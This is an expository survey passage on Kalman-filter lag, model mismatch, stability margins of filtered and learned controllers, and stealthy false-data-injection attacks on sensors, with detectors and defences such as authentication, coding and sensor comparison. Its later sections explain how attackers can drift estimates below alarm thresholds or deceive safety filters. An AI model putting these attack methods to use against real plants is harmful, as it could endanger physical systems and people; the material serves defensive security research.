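e' = (1 − K)(e + r)
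```

and settles at

```
e = r (1 − K) / K = 9.5 r
```

The estimate then changes at the right rate but trails the plant by 9.5 steps, or 19 seconds on a tank with a reading every two seconds. If an unexpected inflow raises the water by 0.2 cm per step, the estimate ends up 1.9 cm too low, and the policy pumps in too much water.

An ordinary smoothing filter has a similar lag. A symmetric window of w readings delays the signal by (w − 1)/2 steps, and *ZAPS-DA* (2026), a paper on smoothing a policy's actions, gives the example of 8 steps for a window of 17. By that formula, the Kalman filter here trails a ramp by as much as a 20-reading average does, and it passes the same share of the sensor noise. Unlike the average, which delays all motion, the Kalman filter delays only motion that its model does not predict. When the pump raises the level, for example, the prediction already includes the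 rise.

A higher gain shortens the lag and lets more noise and tampering through:

| Gain | Lag (steps) | Mean squared error, no ramp | Mean squared error, ramp of 0.1 per step | Share of an alternating perturbation that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.118 | 3.73 | 0.026 |
| 0.095 (Kalman) | 9.5 | 0.095 | 1.00 | 0.050 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.129 | 0.289 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.337 | 0.347 | 0.333 |
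| 1 (raw reading) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A ramp of 0.1 per step equals the standard deviation of the process noise in this example, so the filter is designed for movement of this size, but not for movement that is always in the same direction. The steady drift is enough to make the Kalman filter no more accurate than the raw reading. The best gain during this ramp is about 0.29, which reduces the error to 0.24 but passes more than three times as much of an alternating perturbation as the Kalman gain does.

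A designer can remove the lag by adding the rate of drift to the filter's state. A filter with gains of 0.19 for position and 0.01 for velocity eventually follows a steady ramp with no error, but it passes about 2.4 times as much sensor noise variance as a one-state filter whose errors decay at the same rate. It also overshoots. A constant false offset of ε pushes the position estimate to 1.12ε before it settles at ε, and the worst sequence of false readings produces an error of 1.24ε. If the plant accelerates, the estimate lags again, by 81 times the change in speed per step. *Bias-Variance Trade-off in Kalman Filter-Based Disturbance Observers* (2024) describes a similar compromise in filters that estimate an unknown disturbance. Assuming more process noise removes the bias sooner but increases the steady-state error.

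### Errors that are not lag

Lag disappears soon after the unexpected motion stops, but the error from a wrong model can last as long as the model is wrong. Suppose the tank has a leak of 0.2 cm per step that the model omits. Even when the policy pumps enough to hold the level steady, the estimate stays 1.9 cm too high, and the water settles 1.9 cm below the policy's target level. Unlike a constant sensor offset, this fault shows up in the innovations, which average −2.1 cm instead of zero.

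The filter's covariance P gives no such warning, because it is computed only from the model matrices and the noise settings, and the readings never affect it. *Performance of the Kalman Filter and Smoother for Benchmark Studies* (Kurt and Orguner, 2025) shows that when the plant follows a path the model does not describe, the true mean squared error is the variance caused by sensor noise plus the squared bias. During the ramp of 0.1 per step, P stays at 0.095 while the true mean squared error is 1.00.

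Wrong noise settings cause errors even when the model of the motion is right. *A Kalman Filter-Based Tracking Loop Design for Real-Time Aerospace GNSS Applications* (2026) explains that designers often treat Q and R as tuning parameters that make up for a poor model and set the filter's bandwidth. The settings may therefore be far from the real noise levels. If Q is 100 times too small in the a = 1 example, the gain falls to 0.010 and the mean squared error rises to 0.50, while P is 0.010. If Q is 100 times too large, the gain rises to 0.62 and the error is 0.45, while P is 0.62. The two mistakes reduce accuracy by about the same amount, but they are very different for control because the first filter trails an unmodelled ramp by 99 steps and the second by less than one.

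An extended Kalman filter also makes a linearisation error because it approximates a curve by its tangent. For example, water drains from a tank at a rate proportional to the square root of its depth. If the depth estimate has an error of 2 cm, the tangent gives an average outflow that is off by about 0.03% at a depth of 40 cm and about 3% at 4 cm. The linearisation error grows with the square of the estimation error, so it is worst when lag or tampering has already made the estimate poor. Linearisation is harder for a hopping robot, because a tangent taken just before its foot lands is a poor approximation just after.

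### Why separate design works, and when it stops working

The separation principle lets an engineer design the optimal controller and the optimal filter separately. It holds because the control input cancels out of the error recursion, so probing the plant for information cannot improve the estimate, and no other action can affect its accuracy either. With a quadratic cost, uncertainty about the state adds an amount that no action can change. If the model is exact and the controller is linear, the poles of the complete loop are the controller's poles plus the filter's, so a slow filter makes control worse but cannot destabilise it.

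A learned policy that is optimal when given the true state can lose that optimality when given an estimate. Suppose a tank overflows at 50 cm and the penalty is large. If the level is known to be 48 cm, holding it there may be best. If the estimate is 48 cm with a standard deviation of 2 cm, there is a 16% chance that the tank is already overflowing, and it is better to let the level fall. A policy trained on true levels receives 48 in both cases and takes the same action.

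Part of the stability result still holds. With a linear plant and an exact model, the policy's input is the true state plus an independent disturbance. Whether the loop tolerates that disturbance depends on the policy network. Wafi (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*, points out that engineers can't apply the usual formula for a linear stability margin to a neural policy itself, only to a linear approximation of it around an operating point.

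A wrong model does more damage. If the real actuator is b times as strong as the modelled one, the error recursion becomes

```
e' = (1 − K)(a e + (b − 1) u + w) − K v
```

The control input no longer cancels out of the estimation error, so each action changes the error, which in turn changes the next action. This extra feedback loop appears in neither the estimator design nor the controller design.

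Its effect is easy to calculate for an unstable plant with a = 1.1 and the policy u = −0.3 x̂. The table shows how weak the actuator can be, relative to the model, before the loop becomes unstable.

| Filter gain | Weakest actuator that still stabilises the plant |
|---|---|
| 1 (raw readings) | 33% |
| 0.206 (Kalman) | 59% |
| 0.12 | 82% |
| 0.091 | 100% |

When the policy acts on raw readings, the actuator can lose two thirds of its strength before the plant becomes unstable, compared with 41% when the policy uses the Kalman filter's estimates. If a designer lowers the filter's gain to 0.12 to further suppress fast perturbations, that margin falls to 18%. The filter's prediction assumes that the actuator delivered each correction in full. When the actuator is weak, the estimate therefore shows the plant closer to balance than it is, and the policy's corrections are too small.

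For a one-state plant with *a* between 0 and 1, such as the tank, however, the same algebra shows that the filter never narrows the range of actuator strengths over which a stabilising linear policy keeps the plant stable.

### Doyle's counterexample

By the late 1970s, control engineers knew that, in continuous time, an optimal linear controller with access to the true state could tolerate a halving of the actuator's strength or a phase lag of 60 degrees at the actuator. In *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, Doyle (1978) showed that an optimal controller for a linear plant with quadratic cost and Gaussian noise (LQG) has no guaranteed stability margins when a Kalman filter supplies the state.

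The proof is a plant with two states, one actuator and one sensor:

```
dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w
y      = x₁ + v
```

The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², the process noise has intensity σ, and the sensor noise has intensity 1. The optimal controller multiplies both state estimates by f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the optimal filter multiplies the innovation by d = 2 + √(4 + σ) for both states. If the actuator is m times as strong as the model says, the loop can be stable only if

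```
1 + (1 − m) d f > 0,    that is,    m < 1 + 1/(d f)
```

Since d and f are both greater than 4, an actuator gain 6.25% above nominal destabilises the loop for any q and σ. At q = σ = 1000, an excess of 0.09% is enough. The margin in this example shrinks as the filter gain rises, the opposite of the one-state example, so each loop has to be checked individually rather than judged by a general rule about gain.

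The result depends heavily on how the designer models the noise. In Doyle's plant, the same noise enters both states. If the designer instead assumes that very large noise enters only through the actuator, the loop approaches the stability margins of a controller that receives the true state. This technique, called loop transfer recovery, is a poor fit for defending against false readings because it relies on a very high filter gain, which makes the estimate follow the readings closely.

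In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) concede that their version of Doyle's example is contrived, but they find similar fragility elsewhere, including in a plant that is stable without control. They also show that a discrete-time controller has no guaranteed stability margin even when it receives the true state. In their example, where σ is both the penalty on control effort and the sensor noise variance, the margin against a stronger actuator is below 2√σ. It would therefore not be unusual for a digital controller to be fragile before anyone adds a filter.

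### The same fragility in learned policies

A policy that learns by trial and error can lose its stability margins too, even though it never uses Doyle's formulas. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a version of Doyle's plant sampled every 0.1 seconds, with q = σ = 1000. Their policy was a linear controller with two memory values and four adjustable parameters, with no Kalman filter or model of the plant. The training algorithm tried 100,000 random settings and kept the one with the highest reward.

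| | Kalman filter and optimal controller | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 137,300 | 148,900 |
| Actuator strengths that keep the loop stable | 98.02% to 100.07% | 96.26% to 100.59% |
| Phase margin | 0.070° | 0.396° |

For an oscillation of one cycle per second, a phase of 0.396° corresponds to a delay of 1.1 milliseconds, about a hundredth of the sampling interval. The learned policy is slightly more robust than the optimal one only because training stopped short of the optimum. More training would bring it closer to the optimal policy, which is fragile.

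To restore stability margins, Venkataraman and Seiler multiply each action by a random factor between 1 − b and 1 + b during training. Raising b, which they tried at values up to 0.5, increased the margins but worsened performance, so b controls the trade-off between the two. Adding more process noise during training made the margins smaller. Process noise enters from outside the loop, while a wrong actuator strength changes the loop itself, so training with process noise does not prepare a policy for actuator errors.

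The study's other example is a stable model of a flexible aircraft, with a slow rigid motion and a lightly damped vibration ten times as fast. The optimal controller could fail if the loop gain changed by about 1%. In 100 repetitions of the random search, the gain change that the learned policies were guaranteed to tolerate ranged from about 1% to 40%, at costs 6% to 21% above the optimum. Policies with nearly equal rewards can therefore differ greatly in safety. The study shows that reinforcement learning can produce fragile loops, but it tested only very small linear policies, so it does not show how often this happens with neural networks.

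Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues extend the point to any algorithm that turns recorded data into a linear controller, proving a lower bound on the extra cost of learning. They note that giving the policy a stack of past readings does not avoid this bound. In their version of Doyle's plant, the extra cost is proportional to 1/(Nσ^1.5), where N is the number of recorded runs. If σ is a hundred times smaller, learning to the same standard takes a thousand times as much data, even though the best achievable cost barely changes. If the learner's model of the actuator is slightly wrong, some extra cost remains however much data the learner collects.

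In *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained neural network policies to balance a pole on a cart, using positions that another network estimated from camera images. They hid the top of the pole, which makes balancing harder for any controller. Their formula implies that every controller must amplify sensor noise at some frequency by a factor of at least 2.1 when a tenth of the pole is hidden, and 3.9 when three tenths are hidden. As more of the pole was hidden, the learned policies needed more training and performed worse, and noisier images increased these effects. No estimator can remove the minimum amplification, because it depends on the plant and the placement of the sensor.

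### How much delay learned policies tolerate

Filter lag adds to the control loop's existing delays. According to *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025), only the total of the observation, computation and actuation delays matters for choosing an action. Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2025), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, measured how reward falls as that total grows. They trained policies for simulated robots at fixed delays and added random noise to the actions, scaled as a percentage of the action's range.

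| Robot and action noise | 3 steps | 9 steps | 15 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, none | 8,159 | 5,778 | 5,862 | 3,903 |
| HalfCheetah, 5% | 7,121 | 5,011 | 4,993 | 4,517 |
| HalfCheetah, 20% | 4,929 | 2,903 | 1,907 | 1,301 |
| Humanoid, 2.5% | 5,292 | 5,385 | 5,457 | 740 |

HalfCheetah loses reward early, while the humanoid shows no loss up to 15 steps and then collapses, with its score down to 1,692 at 18 steps. A test at one moderate delay could therefore miss the danger. Wikman and colleagues explain that delay does no harm in principle in a perfectly predictable plant, because a policy with access to its pending actions can work out the present state. With noise, delay is harmful to the extent that the plant behaves unpredictably in the meantime, and a Kalman filter delays this same unpredictable part of the motion.

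These policies had trained with the delay they faced, and policies that have not can do much worse. The robot arm in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chose ten actions per second and moved smoothly with a total latency of about 40 milliseconds. When the experimenters raised the computing time from 5 to 60 milliseconds, for a total of about 95, the arm jittered and its performance fell substantially. In *Homeward* (2026), simulated robots acted on images and joint positions that were 0.25 seconds old, and their success rates fell by 15 to 48 percentage points. When software restored the images to the camera view used in training before passing them to the policy, the loss was 38 to 70 points. The restoration took 0.21 seconds per query, so on a real robot it would cause most of a 0.25-second delay.

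These figures can't be converted directly into steps of filter lag. A pure delay is a harsher test than a filter with a good model, because it holds back all information, including motion the filter would have predicted. An estimator can also reduce the harm from delay. *Decoupled Delay Compensation* (2026) puts a Kalman filter with a learned dynamics model in front of policies trained without delay. The filter predicts the present state from old observations, and the policies handle delay better without retraining. Both this benefit and the lag in the ramp example depend on how much of the plant's motion the model predicts.

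### When an added filter makes a sound loop unsafe

An estimator that is accurate on recorded data can still fail in a live control loop. Cavallazzi, Pérez Cuadrado and Pinelli (2026), in *Offline accuracy is not enough*, simulated water-like flow in a channel, with a controller that reduces drag by blowing and sucking fluid through the wall. The controller works well when it receives the true velocity slightly above the wall. They replaced that velocity with a neural network's estimate from sensors on the wall. The estimate had a correlation of 0.99 with the true velocity on recorded data, but in the live loop the correlation fell below 0.5 within about five control cycles and reached zero within twenty. The simulation broke down shortly afterwards. Small estimation errors had changed the flow so that it no longer resembled the network's training data.

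Smoothing the estimate delayed the breakdown but made the correlation fall faster. The loop became stable after the researchers removed the finest spatial detail from the control signal and retrained the estimator on data from the live loop. Drag then fell by 21.0%, close to the 22.7% reduction that the controller achieves with the true velocity. The controller was a fixed rule, so a learned policy did not cause the breakdown.

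The one-state examples suggest that an added Kalman filter is most dangerous when the plant is unstable without control, the model overstates the actuator's strength, and someone has lowered the gain to suppress tampering. The aircraft example shows that a lightly damped vibration is a warning sign even when the plant is stable. A filter is much safer on a slow tank, where the likely drawback is a level that sits a centimetre or two off target after a leak.

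Mathematical guarantees mainly cover the safer cases, in which the plant is already stable without control. Wafi gives two results for such plants. The first is a condition under which a fixed policy with limited sensitivity keeps a linear plant stable for every constant delay. The second applies to a linear controller with a predictor that compensates for a known delay, and it bounds how wrong the assumed delay may be. For example, if the loop would respond without delay like a simple first-order system with a time constant of 10 seconds, any mismatch below 10 seconds is safe.

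For a neural policy on an unstable plant, the practical check is to simulate the loop with and without the filter, weaken and strengthen the actuator, add delay one step at a time, and record where each version fails. The runs have to start from many states, because a network's sensitivity varies across its inputs. They should also include sustained drifts and leaks, since zero-mean random noise hardly exposes the lag. If the filtered loop fails at an actuator error or delay that is plausible for the real plant, the filter has made the system less safe even without an attacker.

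## Attacks that the estimator's own alarm cannot see

When a Kalman filter's model is right and nobody tampers with the sensors, its innovations average zero, have a known variance and are independent from one step to the next. An engineer can therefore use unusual innovations as an alarm for faults and attacks. Even the constant offset discussed earlier escapes this alarm after about a minute. An attacker who designs an attack to avoid the alarm can do much more damage.

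### The chi-squared detector and the gate

The usual residual detector is the chi-squared detector, which Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems*, call the dominant choice in research. For each reading it computes

```
g = rᵀ S⁻¹ r
```

where r is the innovation and S is its covariance, and it raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold. With one sensor, g is just the squared innovation divided by its variance. For the filter with a = 1 and a gain of 0.095, that variance is 1.105. A threshold of 6.63 gives false alarms on 1% of clean readings and corresponds to an innovation of 2.71 units, where one unit is the standard deviation of the sensor noise. On a tank with a reading every two seconds, this already means 432 false alarms a day, so engineers cannot set the threshold much lower.

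Innovation gating applies the same test, but the filter discards any reading that fails and keeps its own prediction. A single reading that is off by 100 units moves the estimate by 9.5 units without a gate, whereas a gate at 2.71 limits the shift from any single reading to 0.26 units.

A gate can also reject correct readings. If the plant really jumps by ten units, a fixed-gain filter discards practically every reading from then on, and its estimate stays wrong. The same happens if an attacker moves the estimate ten units away from the truth in small steps and then stops. The alarm now sounds at every reading, but the filter cannot recover by itself. Filters that keep updating their covariance are less prone to this, because each discarded reading increases the filter's estimated uncertainty and widens the gate a little.

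### A drift below the threshold

Suppose an attacker tampers with the readings so that every innovation is one unit higher than it would otherwise be. The resulting offset in the estimate follows

```
offset' = a × offset + K × 1
```

An attacker who holds the innovation shift constant cancels the filter's correction, so the old offset is multiplied by a at each reading, rather than by (1 − K)a as under a constant bias. At a = 1, the offset grows by 0.095 units per reading and reaches 9.5 units after 100 readings. The table uses the Kalman gain for each plant.

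| Offset in the estimate | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 readings | 0.28 | 0.95 | 3.3 |
| After 50 readings | 0.42 | 4.8 | 239 |
| After 100 readings | 0.43 | 9.5 | 28,300 |
| Tampering needed in the 100th reading | 1.4 | 10.4 | 28,300 |

The offset levels off on the stable plant and grows exponentially on the unstable one. The last row shows that the tampering has to grow along with the offset, because the attacker must shift each reading by the whole gap between the true state and the filter's prediction, plus one unit.

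Whether the filter bounds the offset therefore depends on what limits the attacker. If the attacker can never change a reading by more than ε, the earlier analysis bounds the offset at ε for a = 1 and 1.63ε for a = 1.1, however long the attack lasts. If only the alarm limits the attacker, the offset has no bound for either plant. Which limit is appropriate depends on how the attacker gets in. A limit per reading suits someone who puts a heater next to a temperature sensor, because the heater can distort the readings only so far. It does not suit someone who rewrites network messages, because they can send any number.

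Checking the range of the readings does not help much, because the policy keeps the reported values within their normal range. For example, in a plant with a = 1 and a target of 40, the policy holds the estimate at 40, so after 100 readings the true value is about 30.5 while the reported readings average about 41. Hashemi and colleagues make the same point about the fixed rules common in industry, such as an alarm on high pressure.

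The one-unit shift raises the alarm rate from 1% to 5.2%, which an operator might notice. A shift of 0.1 raises it only to 1.03%, but takes ten times as long to do the same damage. Hashemi and colleagues define two attacks that are more aggressive. Both assume an attacker who can read and rewrite every sensor and who knows the plant model, the control inputs and the filter's current estimate. A zero-alarm attack keeps every innovation at or just below the threshold. With a = 1 it can move the estimate by 26 units in 100 readings, but the false alarms stop, which is itself suspicious. A hidden attack reproduces the normal rate of false alarms. The innovations that raise those alarms can be any size, so the attack can cause unbounded error even on a stable plant, unless the filter has a gate that discards those readings.

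### When the error can grow without limit

The original condition for unlimited damage comes from Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*. They assume a linear plant with Gaussian noise, a Kalman filter, an optimal linear controller and a failure detector, and an attacker who controls some of the sensors. (Mo's web page for the paper notes that the published proof of one theorem was wrong, although the theorem is correct.) Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Coding Schemes for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems Against Stealthy Data Injection Attacks*, restate the condition. In the notation used here, the attacker can make the error grow without limit, while the change in the innovations stays bounded, if and only if the plant has a direction of motion v that meets three requirements:

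1. The motion does not die out by itself, meaning that Fv = λv with λ at least 1 in size.
2. The attacker controls every sensor that responds to motion in the direction v.
3. False readings can push the estimation error in the direction v, starting from no error.

Authors differ on whether a size of exactly 1 counts as unstable. Jovanov and Pajic (2017), in *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, count it as unstable, and the a = 1 column of the table shows why. Many practical models fall into this class. A drone does not return to an earlier position on its own, so an estimate of its position can drift without limit if the attacker controls every sensor that measures it. A tank that drains faster when fuller does not meet the first requirement.

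However, stability limits the error less when the plant is slow. With a = 0.99, a one-unit shift in the innovations eventually moves the estimate by 8.7 units, almost as far as the a = 1 plant drifts in 100 readings. *The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks* (Sui, Mo and colleagues, 2020) derives a general bound on the error for plants where no stealthy attack can make it unlimited. Designers need to compute this bound for their own plant to find out whether it is small enough.

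Sui and colleagues also cover attackers who can inject control inputs, and they assume the attacker fully knows the plant model. They distinguish attacks that change the innovations by a bounded amount from strictly stealthy attacks, which do not change them at all. Their condition implies that an attacker with access only to sensors can never be strictly stealthy, because the first false reading has to change an innovation before it can change the estimate. An attacker who also reaches the actuators can disturb the plant and subtract the effect from the readings. The Stuxnet malware used a cruder method, sending recorded normal measurements to the monitoring system while it destroyed centrifuges.

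Given the second requirement, the simplest defence is to protect at least one sensor that responds to each unstable motion. The protection need not be continuous. Jovanov and Pajic consider an attacker who may control every sensor, knows the model, the filter and the detector, and knows in advance which messages will carry an authentication code. The attacker cannot alter those messages without being detected. They prove that with occasional authentication, either the estimation error stays bounded or the attack becomes detectable.

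In the drift example, an authentic reading that follows 100 tampered ones has an innovation of −9.5 units, nine times the normal standard deviation. In three automotive case studies, Jovanov and Pajic kept control performance satisfactory under attack while authenticating fewer than 10% of messages. Authenticating so few is useful in cars because a basic message on the internal network holds only 64 bits of data, and an authentication code takes up much of that. Authentication does not help if the attacker feeds a false signal to the sensor itself, since the sensor will then sign a false measurement.

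### Detectors that accumulate evidence

Combining many readings may reveal a shift too small to stand out in one. *Security against false data injection attack in cyber-physical systems* (Chattopadhyay and Mitra, 2018) describes a chi-squared detector that sums g over a window. Over 100 clean readings from one sensor, the sum averages 100 with a standard deviation of 14. A one-unit shift adds about 90, which is easy to detect, but a shift of 0.1 adds only 0.9.

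Averaging the innovations themselves works much better against a steady drift, because positive and negative noise cancel and the drift remains. The average typically reaches three standard deviations after ten readings if the shift is one unit, and after about 1,000 readings (33 minutes on the tank) if it is 0.1 units. By then the estimate has moved by 0.95 units in the first case and 9.5 in the second, so a slower attack does more damage before this detector finds it.

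Even an ideal detector can miss a slow drift. Suppose the attacker spreads the drift evenly over n readings and keeps it small enough that the combined evidence amounts to one standard deviation. Even a test designed for exactly this drift has only a 9% chance of catching it if the chance of a false alarm is set at 1%. For a = 1, the estimate moves by 0.1√n units, or 10 units over 10,000 readings (five and a half hours on the tank). The process noise in this example would typically move the plant just as far in the same time, so the forged movement could have happened naturally. A designer who assumes more process noise lets the attacker move the estimate further at the same risk of detection.

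Chattopadhyay and Mitra describe an earlier attack in which an attacker who can read the true measurements in real time reverses the sign of every innovation. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed innovations have exactly the same distribution as the originals, and no test of the readings can tell them apart, however long it runs. The estimator then makes each correction in the wrong direction. For a = 1, this adds an error of about 0.2√n units after n readings, or 2 units after 100 readings and 20 after 10,000. The attacker cannot choose the direction of this error because it follows the random noise.

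The defence against this attack is to compare sensors with one another. An earlier detector uses a few sensors known to be safe. Chattopadhyay and Mitra's detector doesn't need them. It computes estimates from different subsets of sensors and checks whether they disagree, assuming that the attacker controls at most a certain number of sensors. In their simulations, this raised the probability of detection by up to 75% compared with the earlier detector. Comparison doesn't work if the plant has only one sensor, or if the attacker controls all the sensors and can make them agree.

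Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, put a number on the trade-off between damage and detectability for every possible detector. Their attacker replaces the control inputs and leaves the sensors alone, so the result does not directly cover false readings. The attacker knows the plant model, the noise levels and the control input that the controller intended to send. They call an attack ε-stealthy if no detector that reliably catches it can make its probability of a false alarm fall faster than e^(−εk) after k readings. (This ε measures detectability and has nothing to do with the perturbation budget.) For one sensor, the largest extra error D satisfies

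```
D − ln(1 + D) = 2ε
```

D is the added mean squared error in the predicted reading, divided by the normal variance of the innovations. It is zero when ε is zero, so a perfectly undetectable attack of this kind does no damage. For small ε, D rises steeply, roughly as 2√ε. At ε = 0.01, a detector needs about 460 readings to bring its false-alarm probability down to 1%, and D is 0.21. Without an attack, the a = 1 filter's error on the same scale is 0.095, so this barely detectable attack more than triples the error. At ε = 1, D is 3.5.

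Bai and colleagues' limit is the same for stable and unstable plants, unlike Mo and Sinopoli's condition, because it applies when nobody alters the sensor readings. Any large error in the predicted reading then appears in the innovations, where a detector can find it. Bai and colleagues' work therefore supports the case for sensors that an attacker cannot reach. It also shows that the best attack of this type makes the innovations slightly larger but keeps them random, independent and centred on zero, so averaging them does not reveal the attack.

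### Nonlinear plants and arbitrary controllers

The results so far assume a linear plant, and most also assume a Kalman filter. Khazraei and Pajic (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, drop both assumptions. Their controller can be any function with a memory, provided that small changes in the readings cause only proportionate changes in the memory. An extended Kalman filter followed by a neural network could qualify. They call an attack ε-stealthy if, at every moment, no detector's chance of catching it exceeds that detector's chance of a false alarm by more than ε. This definition is stricter than Bai and colleagues', under which any attack with a positive ε may eventually be detected.

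The main theorem has two conditions. The closed loop must be stable, meaning that two runs with the same noise but different starting points converge exponentially. The plant alone must be unstable, meaning that two runs with the same inputs can start arbitrarily close together and end up far apart. If both hold, an attacker who controls all the sensors can cause an arbitrarily large deviation with an arbitrarily small ε.

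In the proof, the attacker reports the readings of an imaginary plant that starts a tiny distance from the real one. The controller therefore stabilises the imaginary plant, and because that loop is stable, the effect of the small difference in starting point soon disappears from the readings. The real plant receives inputs computed for the imaginary one and moves away from it exponentially.

In the one-state example with a = 1.1, the attack leaves little evidence. With a starting difference of 0.01 units, the shift in the innovations begins at 0.01 and shrinks by 13% at each step. The best possible detector never beats guessing by more than 0.7 percentage points, but the estimation error passes 10 units after 73 readings. Good control makes the attack harder to detect, because a loop that recovers faster from a disturbance also removes the traces of the attack faster.

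What the attacker must know depends on the plant:

- For a general nonlinear plant, the theorem assumes that the attacker knows the plant and sensor models, the true state and the control input at every step.
- A second theorem allows an attacker who only estimates the state, but it needs stronger stability conditions and knowledge of the controller. The evidence that the proof allows for keeps growing as long as the attacker's estimate has an error, so the guarantee weakens as the attack continues.
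- For a linear plant, the attacker needs only F and H, and does not need the filter's gain, the controller or the current state. This removes most of the benefit of keeping the gain secret.

The theorem suggests that learned policies on drones and balancing robots are vulnerable, since these plants are unstable without control. But researchers do not normally prove that a neural policy has the kind of stability the theorem requires, and some successful policies lack it. For example, two runs of a hopping robot can stay out of step forever, so their states never converge. The theorem does not cover such a policy, but the policy may still be vulnerable, because the theorem's conditions are sufficient for an attack and have not been shown to be necessary. For linear plants, *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) states that instability is both necessary and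 sufficient when the attacker can compromise any set of sensors.

### Coded readings and watermarked inputs

If an attacker needs F and H, a defender can try to hide one of them. F describes the physics and is hard to change, but H describes what the sensors transmit, which the defender can change. Miao and colleagues propose multiplying the vector of readings by a secret invertible matrix before transmission and by its inverse on arrival. Clean readings come out unchanged apart from rounding. If an attacker tampers with the coded message without knowing the matrix, decoding changes the direction of the error they added.

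With two identical sensors and a code that rotates their readings by 10 degrees, about 17% of the tampering becomes a disagreement between the sensors. On an unstable plant the tampering has to keep growing, so the disagreement grows too. Miao and colleagues prove that a suitable code makes the change in the innovations grow without limit under an attack designed for the uncoded system. Their construction needs at least two sensors, because with one sensor a code could only rescale the tampering, which would leave a stealthy attack stealthy. On a stable plant, the attacker can keep the tampering small, so the disagreement may stay small.

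Coding takes less computation than encryption and adds no bits to the message, but it gives weaker protection. An attacker who listens to the coded readings and the control inputs can work out the matrix. Without noise, this takes at least N − 1 readings, where N is the number of states or sensors, whichever is larger, so a handful may be enough. Noise makes an exact answer difficult, and Miao and colleagues recommend changing the matrix before the attacker has enough data. Coding also gives no protection if an attacker feeds a sensor a false signal before it encodes its reading.

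In watermarking, the controller adds a small secret random signal to its control inputs, and genuine readings should show the plant responding to it. Old recordings do not contain the response to the current signal, so watermarking can expose an attacker who replays them, as Stuxnet did. Miao and colleagues prove that it does nothing against an attacker who adds calculated errors to live readings from a linear plant. Those readings still contain the response to the watermark, and so does the filter's prediction, so the watermark cancels out of the change that the tampering causes. A watermark also slightly alters every action that a learned policy chooses.

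### Deceiving a safety filter

Designers who do not trust a learned policy sometimes put a safety filter after it. The filter uses the current state estimate to replace the policy's proposed action with the nearest one that keeps the plant inside a safe set. This guarantees safety for any policy, but only if the estimate is right. When the policy and the filter share an estimator, one false estimate can make both the proposed action and the filter's correction wrong.

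In *Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters*, Arnström and Teixeira (2024) study an attacker who shifts the state estimate towards the middle of the safe set. The safety filter then overestimates the distance to the edge of the set and permits actions that are unsafe in the plant's true state. Each false reading stays close enough to the observer's prediction to avoid triggering the alarm. In an earlier paper, they assumed an attacker who knows the plant's dynamics, the safe set and the observer's gain. The attacker in the newer paper knows none of these but can alter the readings and observe the control inputs and the observer's predicted readings. This access is enough to learn a substitute model and an approximate safe set from recorded data.

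The test used a simulated pendulum balanced upright, whose angle had to stay within 0.25 radians of vertical. The motor can hold the pendulum still only within about 0.15 radians of vertical, so safety near the limit depends heavily on the pendulum's speed. The sensor measured only the angle, and the observer had to infer the speed. The attacker recorded 100 seconds of normal operation. The attack began one second into the test, and the pendulum left the safe set while the observer's estimate stayed inside it. The residuals never exceeded ordinary sensor noise. The controller was a hand-designed rule rather than a learned policy, but the safety filter is supposed to work with either.

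The residuals had a clear bias after the attack began, and Arnström and Teixeira's earlier paper describes a detector that tests for this bias. As in the drift example, the detector has to collect enough evidence in time. Without control, a small lean in this pendulum grows about 24-fold every second, so the detector has far less time than it would on a slow tank.

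## Simulation experiments with model-based filters under sensor attack

When a detector raises an alarm, the controller can keep using the suspect readings, give them less weight, ignore every sensor and rely on the model, or work out which sensor is wrong and drop only that one. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) compared these options in simulation.

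### A cart and pole with three sensors

The plant is a pole hinged to a cart, and the controller balances the pole by pushing the cart left or right. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. A wheel encoder measures the cart's position and velocity, an external camera measures the cart's position and the pole's angle, and an inertial sensor measures the cart's acceleration and the pole's angular velocity. Software merges the overlapping measurements, and an extended Kalman filter estimates the state from the result every 5 milliseconds.

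The controller is a linear-quadratic regulator, which multiplies the state estimate by fixed numbers. Because it is not a learned policy, the experiment tests state estimation under attack but not how a neural network responds to the estimates.

Each run lasts 10 seconds and counts as a failure if the pole falls past 90 degrees. The attacker adds constant biases:

| Sensor | Bias | Attack on two sensors | Attack on three sensors |
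|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 0.5 on position and velocity | 3 to 6 s | 3 to 4 s |
| Inertial sensor | 0.9 on angular velocity, 0.2 on acceleration | 4 to 7 s | 4 to 6 s |
| Camera | 0.3 on position, 0.15 radians on angle | none | 6 to 7 s |

In further scenarios the attacker biases only the encoder, for half a second or longer.

Three of the alternatives were outlier-resistant Kalman filters, which lower the gain when a reading is far from its prediction. For example, a filter can multiply its assumed noise variance R by 1 + r²/c², where r is the innovation and c is a tuning constant. Unlike a gate, this rule reduces a reading's influence gradually. In the earlier one-state example with a = 1, an innovation of 5 units normally moves the estimate by 0.48 units, but with this rule and c = 2 it moves the estimate by only 0.07 units.

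Another alternative discarded all sensor readings after an alarm and used the model's predictions instead. Andersson and Dán gave these methods an advantage by tuning the outlier-resistant filters separately for each attack and supplying the prediction-only method with the exact time the attack ended.

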